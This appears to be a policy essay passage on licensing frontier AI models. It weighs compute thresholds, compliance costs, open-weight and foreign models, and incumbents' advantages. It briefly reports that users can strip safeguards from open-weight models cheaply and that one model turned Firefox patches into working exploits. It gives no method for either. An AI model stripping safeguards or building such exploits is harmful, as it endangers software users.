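Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make the most careful case that licensing protects established companies in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.14 billion, and they worry that heavy licensing requirements would similarly be too expensive for smaller AI developers. The estimate includes the cost of failed drugs, so it reflects the difficulty of drug research as well as the strictness of the FDA. They also expect licensing to reduce open access to models, which would make it harder for outsiders to find flaws. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief based on the same research, favors incident reporting and outside audits that the government oversees.

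Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a license would work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2023), they estimate that training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they list, $1.44 per chip-hour. The training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. They argue that anyone with that much money could ignore the law unless governments monitored data centers very closely around the world. They also warn that if thousands of applications run on a few licensed models, one flaw could expose them all, and a job applicant rejected by one company's system could be rejected everywhere.

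The two halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are in some tension, because a license that developers can easily evade does not protect incumbents much. But licensing could still protect incumbents despite evasion if honest startups obey the law and stay out of the market while criminals ignore it. The public would then get less competition without much more safety, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

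Ball adds that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Ball's 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A threshold meant for the frontier will therefore reach companies that may be unable to comply. But Ball doesn't think the AI companies are plotting to keep out competitors, and notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that do so.

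Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, responded to Altman's 2023 testimony with *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, which argues that Altman could easily support a license because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. The group also predicts that startups will avoid growing past whatever size triggers the rules. The $50 million example suggests how strong that incentive could be. If the duty began at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million would gain $20 million in sales and owe $50 million in new costs. Congress could soften this by phasing in duties as a company grows, except for duties such as guarding a model's weights, where partial compliance doesn't make sense.

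### The threshold test

Supporters of licensing mainly reply that thresholds exempt small developers, that training costs keep most newcomers out anyway, and that a license can require incumbents to share access.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposals both use thresholds for computing power and company size. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what such thresholds miss. On a composite of benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, it scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

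6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek V3 nearly matched a recent frontier model, but its training used about one-thirtieth of the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act and one-third of Anthropic's, so neither would have covered it.

This did little harm in 2024 because GPT-4o was not especially dangerous. But a startup might match a more recent model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system, a year later and for a tenth of the cost. A computing threshold may exempt the startup, even though its model has the same ability that justified licensing the first one. If Congress lowers the threshold to include it, a company that spent $50 million on training could have to spend another $50 million a year on compliance. Congress therefore has to give up some safety or some competition if it uses computing power as the trigger for licensing.

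A better trigger for licensing would be a short test of what the model can do. CAISI could offer the test for free, and the government could pay for a full evaluation of any small developer's model that failed. Small developers would still have to bear the cost of protecting their weights from theft, because no regulator can safely waive that requirement.

How well an exemption protects small companies also depends on who can change it. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, also by Ball, examined a 2024 California bill that covered new models only if they cost at least $100 million to train. That minimum did not apply to modified versions of those models, and the bill let the agency decide how much additional computing would bring a modified version under the rules. The agency could therefore have extended the rules to small companies without another vote by legislators.

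The reply that compliance costs little compared with training is convincing for companies at the frontier. If a training run costs $2 billion, $50 million in compliance adds 2.5%, and investors who can fund the training can also fund the compliance. The reply is weaker for companies that stay a few months behind and compete on price. They keep their costs low by skipping the expensive experiments, and a fixed compliance cost could remove most of that advantage.

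Congress could also require license holders to give competitors equal access, similar to the nondiscrimination duties in carrier law. AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement, in which it agreed to license its existing patents, mostly without royalties, gives some evidence of how well that works. Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later inventions that built on those patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies. Free access led to a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications but had no effect inside it, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. Similarly, an access duty for AI would probably help companies that build medical or legal tools, but not a startup that wanted to train a rival model and could not get a license.

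### Open weights and foreign models

Licensing works badly for open-weight models because a released model has no single operator. Revoking the developer's license would leave every copy running. A law could also license cloud companies that run the model for customers, but a criminal group with its own chips could run the model without a cloud company.

Ball notes in the private governance paper that developers often can't monitor how people use an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards with little computing power. A license that required monitoring or permanent safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but accepted that this could change.

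A ban on open-weight models would eliminate some of the cheapest competition. Silicon Continent compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. It argues that such models limit what the leading companies can charge. A regulator might still be right to keep the weights of a dangerous model private, but customers would pay higher prices as a result.

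The best open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The measured gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* estimated it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

A short lag limits what an American license can achieve. Suppose the United States refuses to license a model that is very good at attacking software, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good one six months later. The refusal gives defenders six months to repair their systems. That could prevent a great deal of damage, but it is much less than the "few years" that Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing might gain at most. Open models are already dangerous in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page features an October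 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Whom a license protects also depends on how the law treats foreign models. If American businesses may use Chinese open models freely, the license does little to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because their customers can switch. American startups that train their own models would be worst off, since they would pay for a license that their Chinese competitors did not need. If Congress banned foreign open models too, the American incumbents would no longer face their cheapest rivals, but attackers could still download the weights. Congress could instead let American companies host any model, domestic or foreign, that passes the same safety test. That would treat competitors equally but would not affect copies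 that people run privately.

### Incumbents without a license

Leaving AI unlicensed would not guarantee an open market either. AT&T gained much of its power while regulators paid it little attention. After its main patents expired in the 1890s, independent companies grew to have about half of the country's telephones by 1907. AT&T refused to connect many of them to its long-distance lines and bought others. It agreed to change both practices in 1913, under threat of a government antitrust case.

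Today's leading AI developers have advantages that could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull away from open models by training directly on user feedback, and that their revenue funds further investment. They can also use their best models internally to develop the next ones, and cut off a customer that is about to join a competitor, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Newcomers have no right to challenge these advantages unless a law gives them one.

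Competition without rules can also put careful newcomers at a disadvantage. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in advance, argues that competition rewards developers for releasing products before testing them properly. A startup that spends three extra months on testing may lose its first customers to an incumbent that skipped the tests. If both needed a license, the incumbent could no longer win those customers by testing less.
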